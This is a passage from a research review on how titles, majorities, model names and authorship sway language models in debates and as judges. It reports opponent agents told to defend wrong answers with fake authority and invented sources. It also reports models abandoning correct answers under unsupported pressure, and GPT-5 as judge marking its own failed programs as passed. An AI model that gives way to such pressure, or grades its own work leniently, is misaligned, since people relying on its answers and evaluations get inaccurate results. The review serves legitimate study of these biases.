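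A related test compared an anonymous source with one presented as a self-declared non-specialist. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 19.3% of its answers in response to the anonymous source and 8.1% in response to the non-specialist. Its accuracy after revision was almost ten points higher with the non-specialist.

### Telling models to revise only on evidence

If the label and the unsupported objection do harm, a designer can try telling the model to ignore both. Tang and Lin added a paragraph to the expert prompt that asked the model to revise only if the excerpt supported a change, and to rely on the excerpt rather than the source label if the objection contained no new evidence.

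This worked well against bare answers. Across GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, harmful revisions after an expert's objection fell from 171 to 76, while beneficial ones rose slightly, from 39 to 45. Revision still did more harm than good, but the net loss shrank from 132 answers to 31.

Most of the instruction's benefit disappeared once the expert gave an argument. With the instruction, the share of right answers that Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned fell from 24.7% to 20.2%. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 28.1% to 24.6%, which could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the four newer models showed no significant change. In a padded version, Claude Opus 4.8 reversed more often with the instruction (8.5% against 3.6%). The instruction helps a model discount a title but not spot a bad argument, probably because a bare "no" plainly contains no evidence, whereas a fluent argument about the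 excerpt can look like the support the instruction asks for.

General-purpose prompts are even less selective. When Qu and colleagues asked models to think step by step, harmful revision when facing six wrong peers dropped from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also accepted fewer corrections. Asking them to reconsider after they had answered lowered harmful revision to 41.2% and cut beneficial revision when facing six right peers from 52.7% to 33.4%, mostly because the models went back to their first answers. An instruction that names the evidence at least gives the model a criterion for distinguishing beneficial revisions from harmful ones.

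### One title against a majority

In a group, models can weigh a peer's title against the number of agents on each side. In Qu and colleagues' study, one of the six peers could carry a rank such as "team leader", which indicates position but not knowledge of the subject. In the divided condition, three peers chose the right option and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

Adding the title there raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. The harmful rate rose in all four models, with increases ranging from 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 7.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The fall in beneficial revision came almost entirely from Qwen, whose rate dropped from 55.6% to 47.6%.

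Agreement among the peers mattered far more than titles. Replacing the divided peers with six who backed the same wrong option raised harmful revision by 47.3 points, and giving one of those six a title added another 2.1. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since only one peer gained a title while at least five changed their answers. Still, designers concerned about misleading titles in a group should address misleading majorities first.

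Qu and colleagues also raised the number of titled peers from one to five, with the untitled peers always on the other side. As the number of titled peers grew, models moved toward their answer more often, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. The similar increases show that the models did not distinguish good advice from bad when it came from titled peers. The results do not show that extra titles add influence, because each one also moved another peer to the titled side. With a majority of five to one, the titled peers might have won without any titles.

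Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had the same four models write answers of one to three sentences, in which a model can accept part of a false claim instead of choosing between fixed options. Each model answered, read the views of six named people and answered again. In half of the trials, one of the six had a title. A separate classifier estimated how strongly the final answer supported a specific false claim. The results by title are for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

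| What the six people said | No title | One title |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Evenly split | 17.8% | 17.1% |
| All wrong | 25.5% | 39.7% |

Without peers, the figure was 14.2%. A title made a large difference when all the peers were wrong and almost none otherwise. This is nearly the reverse of the multiple-choice results, where the title had a larger effect when peers were divided than when they agreed.

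The two designs split the peers differently, which may explain the conflict. Guerra and colleagues had three people back the right answer and three back the same false claim. If the title is given to either side equally often, its effects should roughly cancel. In the multiple-choice study, each wrong option had only one supporter, so a title could strengthen an option with little support, but it added less to the right answer, which already led with three supporters. The unanimous conditions also differ. When all six peers were wrong and had no titles, Qwen2.5-7B already abandoned 95.5% of its right multiple-choice answers, so a title could add almost nothing, while the written answers could still change much more.

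The overall loss of quality was modest. The title lowered the final answers' ratings by only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a five-point scale, as scored by judge models that did not see the peers. Presenting the same content as the views of named people, instead of as plain text, lowered ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points.

### When the agent knows its own title

In a live exchange, a title can also change the behavior of the agent that has it. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that devised the IBC, had pairs of agents discuss, over 12 alternating turns, which of two texts was better. One agent was called "General Public" and the other had one of nine titles, such as Judge, Mentor or Expert. The task has no agreed right answer, so the study measures influence, not harm.

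The titled agent's influence came early and did not build up. The researchers recorded its verdict after its first contribution and then checked how often the ordinary agent's verdict matched it. With DeepSeek R1, on one set of 80 examples, the ordinary agent agreed with the Expert 82.5% of the time before the Expert had spoken, 92.5% after four turns and 95.0% after eight. With GPT-4o, agreement rose from 70.0% to 76.3% and then stayed about level.

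The titles denote formal positions, personal standing or expertise. For GPT-4o on the same examples, the average rise over four turns was under 2 points for formal positions and about 8 for the others. Choi, Kwon and colleagues report the same ordering for DeepSeek R1, but that model's average rise on these examples was 10.4 points for both formal positions and expertise. The evidence that expertise outweighs rank therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o.

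In a second experiment, Choi, Kwon and colleagues took transcripts of two ordinary agents and changed only the name and role of the second. At the start, GPT-4o's verdicts for the two speakers matched 91.3% of the time when both were ordinary, 65.0% when the second was an Expert, and 53.8% when it was a Judge. The title had made the second agent less inclined to go along with the first. The researchers infer that authority works less through active submission than through titled agents holding their position while ordinary agents are flexible enough to come to agree.

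The first half of this mechanism, that the titled agent holds steady, has only indirect support because the study recorded that agent's verdict just once, at turn 2. The second half also needs qualifying. After four turns, GPT-4o's ordinary agent agreed with the Expert 70.0% of the time and with another ordinary agent 98.8% of the time. Agreement had risen since the start by 5.0 points with the Expert and 7.5 points with the other ordinary agent, so on these examples the Expert title did not increase the shift toward agreement.

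A titled agent also has to take a side to influence the ordinary agent. When GPT-4o had the title, it scored the two texts as equal in 12% to 45% of its verdicts. In those cases the ordinary agent did not adopt its view, and agreement fell by more than 30 points over the first four turns. When the titled agent preferred one text, agreement rose by roughly as much.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect in groups of three. The agents worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. One agent in each group was the "instructor" and the other two were "students", and the prompts told all three their roles. The instructor had no extra information. Agents bid for the chance to speak, and the instructor won only 14.5% of the time, compared with an equal share of 33%. Its bids were no more urgent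 than the students'.

Tak and colleagues also conclude that groups often fail to keep a right answer from the instructor. When the instructor started out right, the group's average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.295 during discussion, compared with 0.096 when the instructor started out wrong.

Much of that gap may be unrelated to the title, because a group that starts with more right answers has more to lose. The untitled groups show the same pattern, with an average gain when no agent began with the right answer and a loss of 0.105 when all three did. More notably, the titled groups had losses in both cases, whereas the same models without titles gained between 0.02 and 0.12 on average. The role instructions may have disrupted the discussion as a whole without putting any agent in charge of it.

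### A partner, a colleague and a client

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tests newer models by having a model act as a senior associate at an audit firm and estimate a reserve in a client's accounts. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the audit team expected about $1.9 million to $2 million. The partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer then tells the model that its estimate is too high or too low, without offering any reason or document. Wang measured how far the estimate moved as a share of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's.

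The partner's bare opinion moved the average estimate significantly in 9 of 12 model settings (a setting is one model with reasoning off or at a given level). The colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in 7. Rank mattered a great deal in some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved 25 points further across the gap for the partner than for the colleague, who barely moved it. In Claude Opus 5.5 and most of the GPT-6 settings, Wang could not distinguish the partner's effect from the colleague's.

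GPT-6 Astra was the steadiest. It never changed its estimate in response to the colleague, the outside reviewer or the financial officer. It sometimes changed its estimate for the partner, but the average shift was 1.4 points larger than after a neutral request to confirm the estimate, a difference well within chance. Astra did respond to evidence, since supporting documents from the client had moved its initial estimates by 70 points of the gap.

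The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 gave way almost only when the challenger wanted a more cautious estimate, and their new figure was usually close to what the audit team had expected. Models that simply obeyed would have revised their estimates in both directions, as Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 did when the partner challenged them. The challenge may instead have prompted the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 to redo the calculation.

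The client's financial officer had the most impressive title of the four but the least influence. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never lowered their estimates toward the client's figure at the officer's request. The outside reviewer had about as much influence as the colleague, so belonging to the same firm made little difference. Wang concludes that models distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one. The estimates have no right answer, so the study cannot show whether giving way did harm. Wang also proposes instructing models to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence, but did not test this.

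### What could reconcile the findings

These experiments differ most clearly in which model receives the title. Tang and Lin, Qu and colleagues, Guerra and colleagues, and Wang show the source's title to a model that reads scripted statements from that source. The reader's response depends on what the title suggests about the source's reliability and motives. That would explain why a warning of fallibility cancels the effect of expertise, and why a financial officer under audit fails to persuade the reader. It does not explain why "team leader" should sway an answer to a logic question, so some of the response is probably a learned habit of deferring to rank.

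When an agent is told its own title, as in the other two studies, the title can change what it says and how firmly. Whether this gives the agent influence depends on the rules of the discussion. In the pairs that Choi, Kwon and colleagues studied, the titled agent spoke every second turn and faced no majority. The instructors that Tak and colleagues studied spoke less than their share and faced two students. Models in those three-agent groups followed majorities more readily than people do, so two students who agreed could easily outweigh one quiet instructor. Both results also fit the larger effect of headcount in the scripted tests.

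Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between models. With identical arguments, the label's effect was about 5 points in the older models and about 2 in the newer ones, and a partner had little effect on GPT-6 Astra. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4, which are also recent, deferred to the partner in most trials, so a developer cannot infer a model's deference from its age or general ability.

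A direct test of the explanation would run live debates under four conditions: only the speaker is told that it is the expert, only the listeners are told, both are told, or neither is. Telling only the speaker should be enough to produce the authority effect if it comes from the speaker's firmness, while telling only the listeners should be enough if it comes from their trust. None of these six studies ran all four conditions.

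## Do models defer to stronger models and to well-known developers?

The claim that models "defer to stronger models" can mean that they follow peers that are actually stronger, peers that the prompt describes as stronger, or peers with a famous name such as ChatGPT or Claude. These can differ, since a prompt can call a weak model an expert or fail to mention that a peer is much stronger. Only descriptions and names are identity cues. If an agent does not know who wrote an answer, a stronger peer can persuade it only through the answer itself.

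### Stronger opponents without names

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one "representative" agent the opinions of five peers and asked it for a final answer. Some peers tried to answer correctly. The researchers told the others, the opponents, to defend a particular wrong option with a one-sentence reason, and varied which model wrote those reasons. The table shows the representative's accuracy when three of the five peers were opponents. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and in the two tool tasks the agent decides whether a request needs an outside tool and which tool fits it.

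| Representative | Task | Qwen2.5 7B opponents | Qwen2.5 14B opponents | GPT-4o opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | BBQ | 75.0% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | 29.9% | 22.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tool needed? | 46.4% | 28.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Which tool? | 69.5% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BBQ | 78.9% | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU-Pro | 37.4% | 31.3% | 35.1% |
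| Qwen2.5 14B | Tool needed? | 39.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Which tool? | 66.0% | 58.7% | 56.1% |

In every row, the larger Qwen model lowered scores by 5 to 30 points more than the smaller one did. When only one of the five peers was an opponent, replacing the smaller model with the larger one lowered scores by about 6 points on one task and less than 2 on the rest.

Ko and colleagues call this effect "perceived expertise", which they define as something a reader infers from the quality of a message. The representative had no information about its peers beyond their opinions, which came in random order and each began with "Response from agent" and a number. The experiment did not measure what the representative inferred. Changing the model behind an opinion also changed the wording of its reasons, so better-written arguments explain the result just as well. Batra and colleagues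 found that a peer's reasoning generally influenced their models more than its answer alone did, although the relative influence varied between models.

Some of the better writing may have included claims of authority. The opponents' instructions allowed them to use "fake authority" and invented sources, and a stronger model may do this more convincingly. In a separate test, Ko and colleagues told opponents to present themselves as credible experts. This misled the 14B representative more often on MMLU-Pro, but not the 7B one. Length probably explains little, since the stronger models' reasons were typically fewer than ten words longer.

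An opponent's general capability does not predict the damage well either. GPT-4o is generally more capable than Qwen2.5 14B but was the less effective opponent in five of the eight rows and tied in a sixth. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by arguments from their own family. So the evidence that strength matters comes mostly from comparing small and large models within the Qwen and Gemma families.

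The study also does not measure deference, because the representative never saw an earlier answer of its own. It was instructed to integrate the views of all the agents and to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", without explaining its reasons. When three of five peers agree on an option, choosing that option is close to following those instructions.

### Right answers from stronger peers

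Experiments with opponents that defend wrong answers show only how a strong model can mislead. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) also studied honest peers in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*. They put two copies of one model, the receivers, in a debate with one copy of another. As a control, they ran the same debate with three copies of the receiver to measure how much the receivers improve without the other model.

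They measure uptake by "reception", the share of cases in which the receiver is right after one exchange, counting only cases where it started out wrong and the peer started out right. If models deferred to strength as such, reception should rise with the peer's lead, which is the difference in accuracy before the debate. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B paired with three stronger peers on hard mathematics problems. The gain is the receivers' improvement beyond the control.

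| Peer | Peer's lead (points) | Reception | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.1 | 52.2% | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.1 | 62.2% | 7.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.5 | 60.4% | 16.9 |

GPT-OSS-120B had more than twice Gemma's lead and produced about twice the gain, but Qwen accepted its right answers no more readily than Gemma's. The gain was larger because GPT-OSS-120B was right more often. The 95% interval for the difference in reception, the rate at which a model accepts its peer's right answers, runs from −13.0 to 9.9 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Across nine other pairings of models, reception ranged from 14.7% to 83.3% and was not significantly related to the peer's lead.

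Nilayam and colleagues summarize the pattern in a formula:

gain ≈ κ × lead × reception,

where κ is a constant that they estimated at 1.09, and a negative lead counts as zero. The idea is easiest to see if the peer knows everything the receiver knows and can also solve another 21.5% of the questions. A receiver that accepts 60% of those extra answers would gain about 13 points. The formula fits the nine pairings almost perfectly (R² = 0.995), but the researchers caution that part of this fit is built in, because reception and gain come from the same answers. A better test used the constants from those pairings and Qwen's reception with Gemma to predict its gain with GPT-OSS. The prediction was 15.1 points, against an actual gain of 16.9.

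A model can accept correct answers from a weaker peer as readily as from a stronger one. On 300 questions that require combining several facts, Gemma 3 12B received answers from Qwen2.5 7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate. When Gemma was wrong and Qwen was right, Gemma switched to the correct answer 62.5% of the time. When both were wrong, Gemma corrected itself only 4.9% of the time. But Gemma also adopted wrong answers, so its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points more than in the control. Gemma apparently followed individual answers, right or wrong, with little regard to which model was better overall.

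The results were different when Nilayam and colleagues told the peer to defend a wrong answer. Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 6.0% of its right answers with GPT-OSS as the opponent and 2.6% with Gemma. Across the nine pairings, models also tended to abandon more right answers when the opponent's lead was larger. A plausible explanation is that a modest model can present a correct solution well enough to convince a reader, but making a false one look sound takes more skill. This would fit the results of both this study and Ko and colleagues' study without assuming that models defer to stronger ones.

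Other debates also contradict the idea that weaker models simply defer to stronger ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could lower accuracy even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents often gave up right answers after reading their peers' reasoning. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents corrected themselves 80% of the time when GPT-5 mini supplied the opinions and 93% of the time when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did. The paper attributes this to weaker models being unable to judge the quality of the opinions they read, which would mean that better reasoning does not always help them.

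In *When Order Matters* (2026), agents spoke one after another, and a strong agent's influence grew with its lead over two weaker ones. But it had less influence when it spoke last, especially if its lead was small, and letting it speak first raised final accuracy by 2.3 points on average. Soffer and colleagues found that larger models were less likely to follow the majority when six of seven peers gave the same wrong answer and the other gave the right one.

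### Status labels that contradict ability

An experimenter can test whether announced strength has an effect of its own by giving the weaker model the higher status. Barkett (2026) tried this in a master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, using a design from sociology. According to expectation states theory, developed by Joseph Berger and colleagues, members of a group form expectations about how well each of them will do at a shared task. Members who are expected to do better get more chances to speak, better evaluations and more influence, which seems to confirm the expectation. Rank, occupation or gender can shape these expectations even when they have no bearing on the task.

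Berger and colleagues tested the theory in 1972 with pairs of US Air Force enlisted men. Both men in a pair had the same rank, but the researchers led each to believe that his partner's was different. The men judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white, saw their partner's choice, and chose again. The partner's supposed rank influenced how often they stuck to their first choice, even though rank has nothing to do with judging patterns.

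Barkett replaced the patterns with film reviews. Two models each rated how positive a review was on a scale from 0 to 1. They then received descriptions of each other, saw both ratings and rated the review again. A model "deferred" if its rating moved toward its partner's by more than 0.01. In trials with status labels, one model was described as the "senior expert and team leader" and the other as the "junior trainee". The table gives deference rates for about 500 trials per row.

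| Pair | Status | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano and a copy | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and a copy | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
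| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | No information | 75.8% | 75.4% |

In the identical pairs, the labels made the senior model defer less and the junior model defer more. When the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was labelled senior, both models deferred about equally. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, and suggests that models have some implicit sense of their relative abilities that a label cannot override.

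That conclusion is doubtful. The models exchanged only numbers, and the prompts that introduced the partners gave no model names, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no way to infer that its partner was better. Both models also deferred at nearly the same rate, about 76%, in the mixed pairs with equal status or no information. If capability determined deference, the stronger model should have deferred less than the weaker one.

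The higher rate in mixed pairs may come from the way Barkett counted deference. A model cannot move toward its partner if both gave the same rating, but the total still includes those trials. Copies of one model probably give identical ratings more often than two different models do, which would lower their measured deference rate. In the identical pairs with status labels, the junior deferred in 59.2% of trials, so the ratings must have differed in at least that many. If they also differed in 59.2% of trials in the equal-status pairs, those copies deferred in about 72% and 74% of their disagreements. That is close to the rate in the mixed pairs, so the higher rate there could arise even if the models had no sense of their relative ability.

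The reversed labels may also have failed simply because GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored them, since it deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever the labels. GPT-4.1 nano became much firmer as a senior, but as a junior in a mixed pair it deferred about as often as it did with equal status. To separate the effect of ability from such quirks, the experiment would need pairs of GPT-3.5 Turbo copies and more than one combination of models.

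The labels also conveyed more than strength. When Barkett described only credentials and experience in a pilot study, the gap between the two partners' deference rates was 6 points, which could be due to chance. The 35-point gap appeared after the prompts also stated whose judgment should take precedence. Barkett accepts that the models may have been following an instruction about how to weigh the ratings. The thesis does not report whether the revised ratings were more accurate, so it is unclear whether deferring did any harm.

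A stated track record is a cleaner signal of a peer's strength, because it describes how often the peer is right and contains no orders. Batra and colleagues found that it shifted answer preferences more than professional status did in all three of their models. Models in Tang and Lin's study also responded more strongly to experts with a track record. But neither team told the models that a peer was a larger or newer model, and they might not treat that as equivalent to a record of right answers.

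### The same blog posts under different names

A developer's name gives no explicit information about ability, so any effect it has depends on what the reader associates with it. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write short blog posts for ten titles. The same models then chose the best of the three posts for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this without author names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names.

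The names greatly changed which posts the models chose. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names, 60.0% when they carried its own name, 54.2% when they carried ChatGPT's and 18.5% when they carried Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without names, 11.3% under its own name and 51.4% under Claude's. ChatGPT chose its own posts half the time without names and about a quarter of the time under Gemini's name.

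Saraf and colleagues conclude that the Claude label raised scores and the Gemini label lowered them, whichever model had written the text. The penalty for the Gemini label is the more consistent finding. The Claude label's advantage was limited, since Claude Sonnet 4 preferred its own posts labeled as ChatGPT's to Gemini's posts labeled as Claude's. The effect of any single label is also hard to measure because all three changed at once. The judges had to choose one post, so a penalty for the Gemini label benefits the other two.

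*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes the study for using real names, which make it hard to separate a model's preference for itself from the effect of a developer's reputation. It adds that the models may have recognized their own style, and that the posts differed in quality. Differences in style and quality alone cannot explain why the same posts did better under one label than another, but they could change how much a label mattered. A judge might react differently to a false name on a text it recognizes as its own.

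A more serious weakness is that the judges voted on the same ten titles throughout, although figures such as 1.34% show that they voted many times. The paper reports no significance tests. A name's associations may also change as developers release new models, so the poor result for "Gemini" in 2025 is weak evidence of how current models would treat the name.

The label changed ratings by at most 12 percentage points, compared with up to 50 for choices. It affected informativeness ratings the most and conciseness ratings hardly at all. An agent in a debate also has to settle on one answer, so when two answers are close, a modest change in how good a peer's argument seems could change its choice.

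### When "an LLM" wrote the statement

A much larger study found that telling models a text came from a language model only slightly affected their agreement with it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model) write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified LLM, or one of the four models.

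Compared with no source, the label "LLM" lowered average agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok, and raised it by 0.60 for o3-mini. The label "a person" had similarly small effects. Mistral's agreement with statements on the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was 94.8% when they were attributed to Grok 2 or o3-mini and 94.5% when they were attributed to DeepSeek. But the models agreed with more than 90% of the content even without a source, so a respected name could not have raised agreement much.

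Nationality mattered far more. The label "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's average agreement by 6.2 points, the largest drop of the four models, and by 24.4 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare likewise fell from 95% to 0% when the author was labeled American, on the grounds that the proposal did not fit the American system.

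Germani and Spitale argue that the models' agreement with a statement reflected how well it fitted the views associated with its author, rather than hostility to a nationality. This makes agreement a poor measure of trust. It also suggests that a developer's name could matter on political questions because of the developer's home country, even if the name has no effect on a mathematics problem.

### From judging a text to revising an answer

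Both studies asked models to judge texts, whereas a debating agent has its own answer to keep or give up. A model judging blog posts has no earlier answer to defend and no correct answer to find, so a name can easily decide a close call. An agent working on the cube question could check the factorization and ignore the name. But a debate also gives names more chances to influence an agent, because it reads its peers' messages again in every round. The studies make it plausible that names affect deliberation, mostly on close or subjective questions, but they don't measure how often an agent would switch answers.

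There is very little direct evidence on whether models defer to stronger models or well-known developers. No published debate experiment appears to have changed only a peer's model name or stated size while keeping its text fixed. Soffer and colleagues come closest by naming the peer's model family, but this also tells the model reading the text whether the peer belongs to its own family. Del Giudice and colleagues found that false family names affected live agents, but not necessarily because the agents took a famous name as a sign of a better answer.

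A wrong answer can also sway models when no name is attached to it, which limits how much a name could add. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open-weight models on seven sets of questions. The models abandoned 10.3% of their right answers when they were simply asked again, and 66.5% when the prompt repeated a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. In prompts like these, a famous name could raise the rate by at most 33.5 percentage points, although an unimpressive name might lower it.

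## Do models favor their own answers?

A debating agent reads its own earlier answer next to its peers' answers, so the outcome depends on how it treats both. Most of the evidence on this comes from a different task, judging. Developers often use a language model to grade answers or pick the better of two, and the model may have written some of those answers itself. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants.

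### Why picking one's own text proves little

In the usual test, a model reads a question and two unattributed answers, one its own and one from another model, and picks the better one. Researchers ask twice, with the order swapped, because many models tend to favor the answer in a particular position. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that when they swapped the order of two news summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

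Even with the order balanced, a judge that mostly picks itself may simply be right. Suppose a judge compares its answers to 100 questions with another model's, and its own answer is better on 70 of them. It picks itself on 66 of those 70 and on 12 of the other 30, which makes 78 in all. A perfect judge would have picked this model 70 times, so the excess is 8 points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split such an excess into credit that the judge did not earn and merit that it failed to recognize:

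excess = 0.30 × (12/30) − 0.70 × (4/70) = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08.

All 12 unearned wins come from questions on which the judge did worse than its rival, so the judge may be bad at judging answers to those questions, whoever wrote them, rather than biased toward its own. An experimenter can test this by replacing the judge's 30 weaker answers with equally weak ones from a third model. If the judge picks 11 of those over the rival's better answers, authorship accounts for only one of the 12 unearned wins.

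### Who decides which answer is better?

All of these corrections need a standard of quality independent of the judge. For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama rated the two models level at 50.0%. The outside judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own work even though it favored itself over Llama. Very small models greatly overrated their own answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B favored its answers by 41.7 points more than the outside judges did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

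To check the outside judges, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. People preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, and the outside judges preferred it 66% of the time. But people and the judges agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, compared with about 54% expected by chance given those preference rates. The method is therefore better at estimating a model's average quality than at showing that a particular verdict was biased.

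Questions with an answer key avoid this problem. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models judged their own solutions against those of seven other models on mathematics, exam questions and programming. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two solutions was right, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution, that solution was the right one 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still picked it in 86% of cases. Both figures can hold because the model seldom made mistakes on these problems. The second figure is worrying for debate, because an agent needs its peers to correct it when it is wrong.

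Human votes are a third standard, and the bias measured against them depends heavily on the formula. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The paper defines the bias as the difference between these rates, 52 percentage points.

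The same counts give a much smaller estimate of GPT-4's self-preference, 2.3 percentage points, if it is measured as how much more often GPT-4 chose its own reply than people did. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs (87.6%), and GPT-4 preferred its own in 2,012 (89.9%). People rarely preferred the weaker models' replies, and when they did, the two replies were probably close in quality, so even an impartial judge would often have disagreed with them. The larger estimate includes many such disagreements.

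### Recognition or familiarity

One explanation of self-preference, which Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. Without special training, GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to do the same using examples from 500 articles, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the trained models, self-preference rose linearly with the ability to recognize their own text. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation cannot prove that recognition causes the preference.

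Wataoka and colleagues suggested a simpler cause. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity because it consists of words the model was likely to produce. Most of the judges they tested favored low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and did so about equally whether or not they had written the replies. On this account, a judge favors any text that resembles what it would have written, even if another writer produced it. The study could not test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available.

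The explanations lead to different predictions for a debate. If familiarity is the cause, an agent should also favor a peer whose writing resembles its own. If recognition is the cause, the agent must first work out which text is its own, and telling it in the prompt should have a similar effect.

### What remains after a fair comparison

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with the replacement test described above, using 16 models and nine sets of questions. They measured the probability that a judge gave to its own inferior answer, then subtracted the probability it gave to another model's inferior answer to the same question. The difference is the part of the judge's preference for its own answers that authorship could explain.

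| Judge | Task | Probability of picking its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |
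| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

On average, the replacement test accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The summaries are the most striking case because they come from the study that linked self-preference to recognition. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries fewer votes than it gave other models' inferior ones. This result is less secure than those with answer keys because GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior.

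Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to judges being uncertain about questions they cannot answer. Some of it could equally come from confident error, as when a judge shares a misconception with the other model and approves any answer based on it. In either case, it doesn't matter who wrote the answer. The remaining self-preference is concentrated in capable models, notably the larger Qwen models, but some of these estimates rest on very few cases. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 usable mistakes in mathematics and 50 on MMLU.

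Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect in one newer model. Their judges read one answer at a time, rather than comparing answers, and decided whether it met each requirement in a list, called a rubric. For programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the requirements were tests that a computer could run, so whether a program met them was not a matter of taste. GPT-5's programs failed 337 of these tests, and GPT-5 as judge marked 128 of them, or 38.0%, as passed. It made the same mistake on an average of 1.9% of the tests failed by other developers' models, a ratio of about 20.

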